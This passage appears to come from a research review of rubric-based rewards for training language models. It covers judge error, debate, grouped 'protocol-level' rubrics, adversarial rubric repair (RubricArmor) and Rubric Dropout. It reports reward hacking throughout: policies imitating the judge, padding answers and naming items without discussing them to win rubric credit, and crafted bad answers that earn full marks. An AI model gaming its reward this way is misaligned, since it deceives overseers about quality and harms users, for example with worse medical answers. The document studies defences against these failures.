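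To reduce judge error, a developer can use a stronger judge, one that gives verdicts without written reasoning, or one fine-tuned to reject empty answers. For mathematics, the developer can also remove the question from the judge's prompt. An exposure audit can suggest which weakness the policy will exploit first.

Debate gives the judge more information by having one model defend an answer and another criticize it. The critic has a reason to point out errors that the judge would otherwise miss. Kenton and colleagues found that a policy trained without debate learned to insert commentary imitating the judge, and that debate training reduced reward hacking. Their problems have known answers, so they could measure accuracy without a second judge. On open-ended tasks, debate would still depend on the judge's ability to tell sound criticism from merely persuasive criticism.

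### Criteria that earn credit only together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that the usual weighted sum causes much of the damage in rubric training, because an answer can make up for a critical omission by meeting several easy criteria.

The study's protocol-level rubrics, published in September 2026, sort the criteria into two to five groups, and a group earns credit only if the answer meets everything in it:

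$$r = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{j \in k} c_j}{\sum_k W_k}$$

$W_k$ is the total weight of group $k$, and the product is 1 only if every $c_j$ in the group is 1. Suppose one group in the ibuprofen rubric contains the warning about bleeding, the advice to see a doctor and the instruction not to stop the blood thinner, and another contains only the safer painkiller. An answer that leaves out only the warning about bleeding scores 0.3/2.9, or about 0.10, compared with 0.66 under the weighted sum. An answer that leaves out only the painkiller still scores 0.90.

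Before training, a language model rewrites each group of criteria as a short description, and the judge gives one verdict per description. Each description ends with a failure clause, which names a fault that makes the whole group fail, such as delaying urgent care. These clauses can penalize faults missing from the original criteria.

The researchers first tested the incentives by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical questions and measuring how the reward changed. Under the weighted sum, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Under protocol-level rubrics, the first edit raised the reward by 2.2 points and the second lowered it by 2.2. Recommending a needless high-risk test made almost no difference under the weighted sum but lowered the reward by 5.8 points under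 protocol-level rubrics.

They then trained Qwen3-4B with several versions of the reward, three times each. In the table, coverage is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each question. Appropriateness is the score on the physicians' held-out criteria, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded both.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
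| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Original criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall rating from the original criteria | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Protocol-level rubrics | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while forcing shorter answers recovered almost none. This is good evidence that how a reward combines criteria matters, in addition to the missing penalties that Mahmoud and colleagues emphasized.

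The evidence for protocol-level rubrics in particular is weaker. In medicine, they did no better than asking the judge for one overall rating, a method that requires no rewriting and that Gunjal and colleagues had already found to work best. Their advantage was clearer in science, where they recovered 7.5 points of appropriateness, compared with at most 3.2 for the versions that kept the original wording.

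Too much grouping also weakens training. When the researchers merged everything into a single group, all the answers to a prompt received the same reward about two-thirds of the time, so GRPO could learn nothing from them.

Even the best trained policy remained well below the untrained model on appropriateness. The group scores are still added together, so a policy can make up for failing one group by satisfying another. Answers also grew from about 3,000 characters to 9,800. When judging without a rubric, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 80% of the medical comparisons where it picked a winner, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 33%. The remedy clearly improves on the weighted sum, but the evaluators disagree on whether it makes training worthwhile in medicine.

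### Attacking the rubric before training

Grouping can't help when no criterion covers a fault. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RubricArmor, a method for finding such omissions before training begins. In each of up to seven rounds, a language model writes a bad answer meant to satisfy the entire rubric. If the judge gives the answer full marks and another model confirms that it has a serious defect, a repair model revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model approves the change.

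One rubric, for example, checked only whether an answer named the capital of France, so an answer that named Paris could earn full marks even if it placed the city in Asia. The repaired rubric also checks the city's location. Similarly, an attack on the ibuprofen rubric could reveal that it doesn't penalize claiming the drug is harmless if taken with milk.

The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers with a known preference, measuring how often the preferred answer scored higher. RubricArmor averaged 77.1% accuracy over nine test sets, compared with 74.0% for the best alternative and 70.1% for rubrics written in a single attempt. Without the instruction to exploit the rubric, the same process reached 72.8%, so the attacks themselves seem to help. In reinforcement learning, the repaired rubrics gave the best results in 13 of 15 settings across three policies.

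Accuracy on labeled pairs of ordinary answers measures resistance to exploitation only indirectly. In the main experiments, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote the attacks, confirmed the defects and repaired the rubrics, so a defect that it fails to detect never counts as a successful attack. The repairs also stop before training starts, so they can't address a strategy that only the policy finds.

### Changing the criteria at every step

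*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, August 2026) removes a random share of the rubric's criteria from the reward at each training step, always keeping at least three. It doesn't change the judge or the wording of the rubric. The reward uses the same remaining criteria for every answer in a GRPO group, so the rewards stay comparable. The judge still grades the full rubric in one call, so the method requires no extra judging.

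Dropout makes rewards less predictable for answers that depend on a single criterion. Let $d_k$ be the difference between an answer's verdict on criterion $k$ and the group's average, and let $f$ be the probability of dropping each criterion. Before GRPO rescales the scores, the answer's lead over the group has

$$\text{mean} = (1-f)\sum_k w_k d_k, \qquad \text{variance} = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2 d_k^2$$

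Suppose one answer leads by 4 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four. With half the criteria dropped at random, both lead by 2 points on average, but the first loses its entire lead half the time and the second only one time in 16. A shortcut that works on one criterion therefore gets a noisier reward than a broad improvement. Dropout doesn't change which answer leads on average, so it should do less against an error that the judge makes on many criteria at once. Yang and colleagues present this argument as motivation and don't claim to have established the mechanism.

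They trained Qwen3 models against GPT-4o-mini and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the answers to separate test prompts every 20 steps. These are Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter policies:

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
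| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

In science, judging by Claude's verdicts, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 37.3% of the criteria late in ordinary training and 29.5% when half the criteria were dropped. By step 600, the science score had still fallen 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points with none dropped. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained.

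Random dropping also works poorly when a rubric has redundant criteria. If three criteria test the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues' Block Dropout drops criteria with similar wording together, which raises that figure to 50%. In their main comparisons, it improved Claude's scores by 0.8 to 2.8 points over ordinary dropout.

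Some of these gains may be due to chance. Yang and colleagues trained most configurations once, but they ran both kinds of dropout twice for the 4-billion-parameter medical policy. Ordinary dropout scored 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in the other, while training without dropout scored 23.2. Block Dropout scored 25.1 and 25.9, both above one ordinary dropout run and below the other. The gains in science at 8 billion parameters are larger than the variation between runs, but most of the medical gains are not.

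Stopping training at the right time could matter more than dropout. In science, the 8-billion-parameter policy trained without dropout peaked at 67.5, about ten points above the late average of the best dropout run. The training judge's score kept rising past that peak, so a developer would need another, reliable signal to know when to stop.
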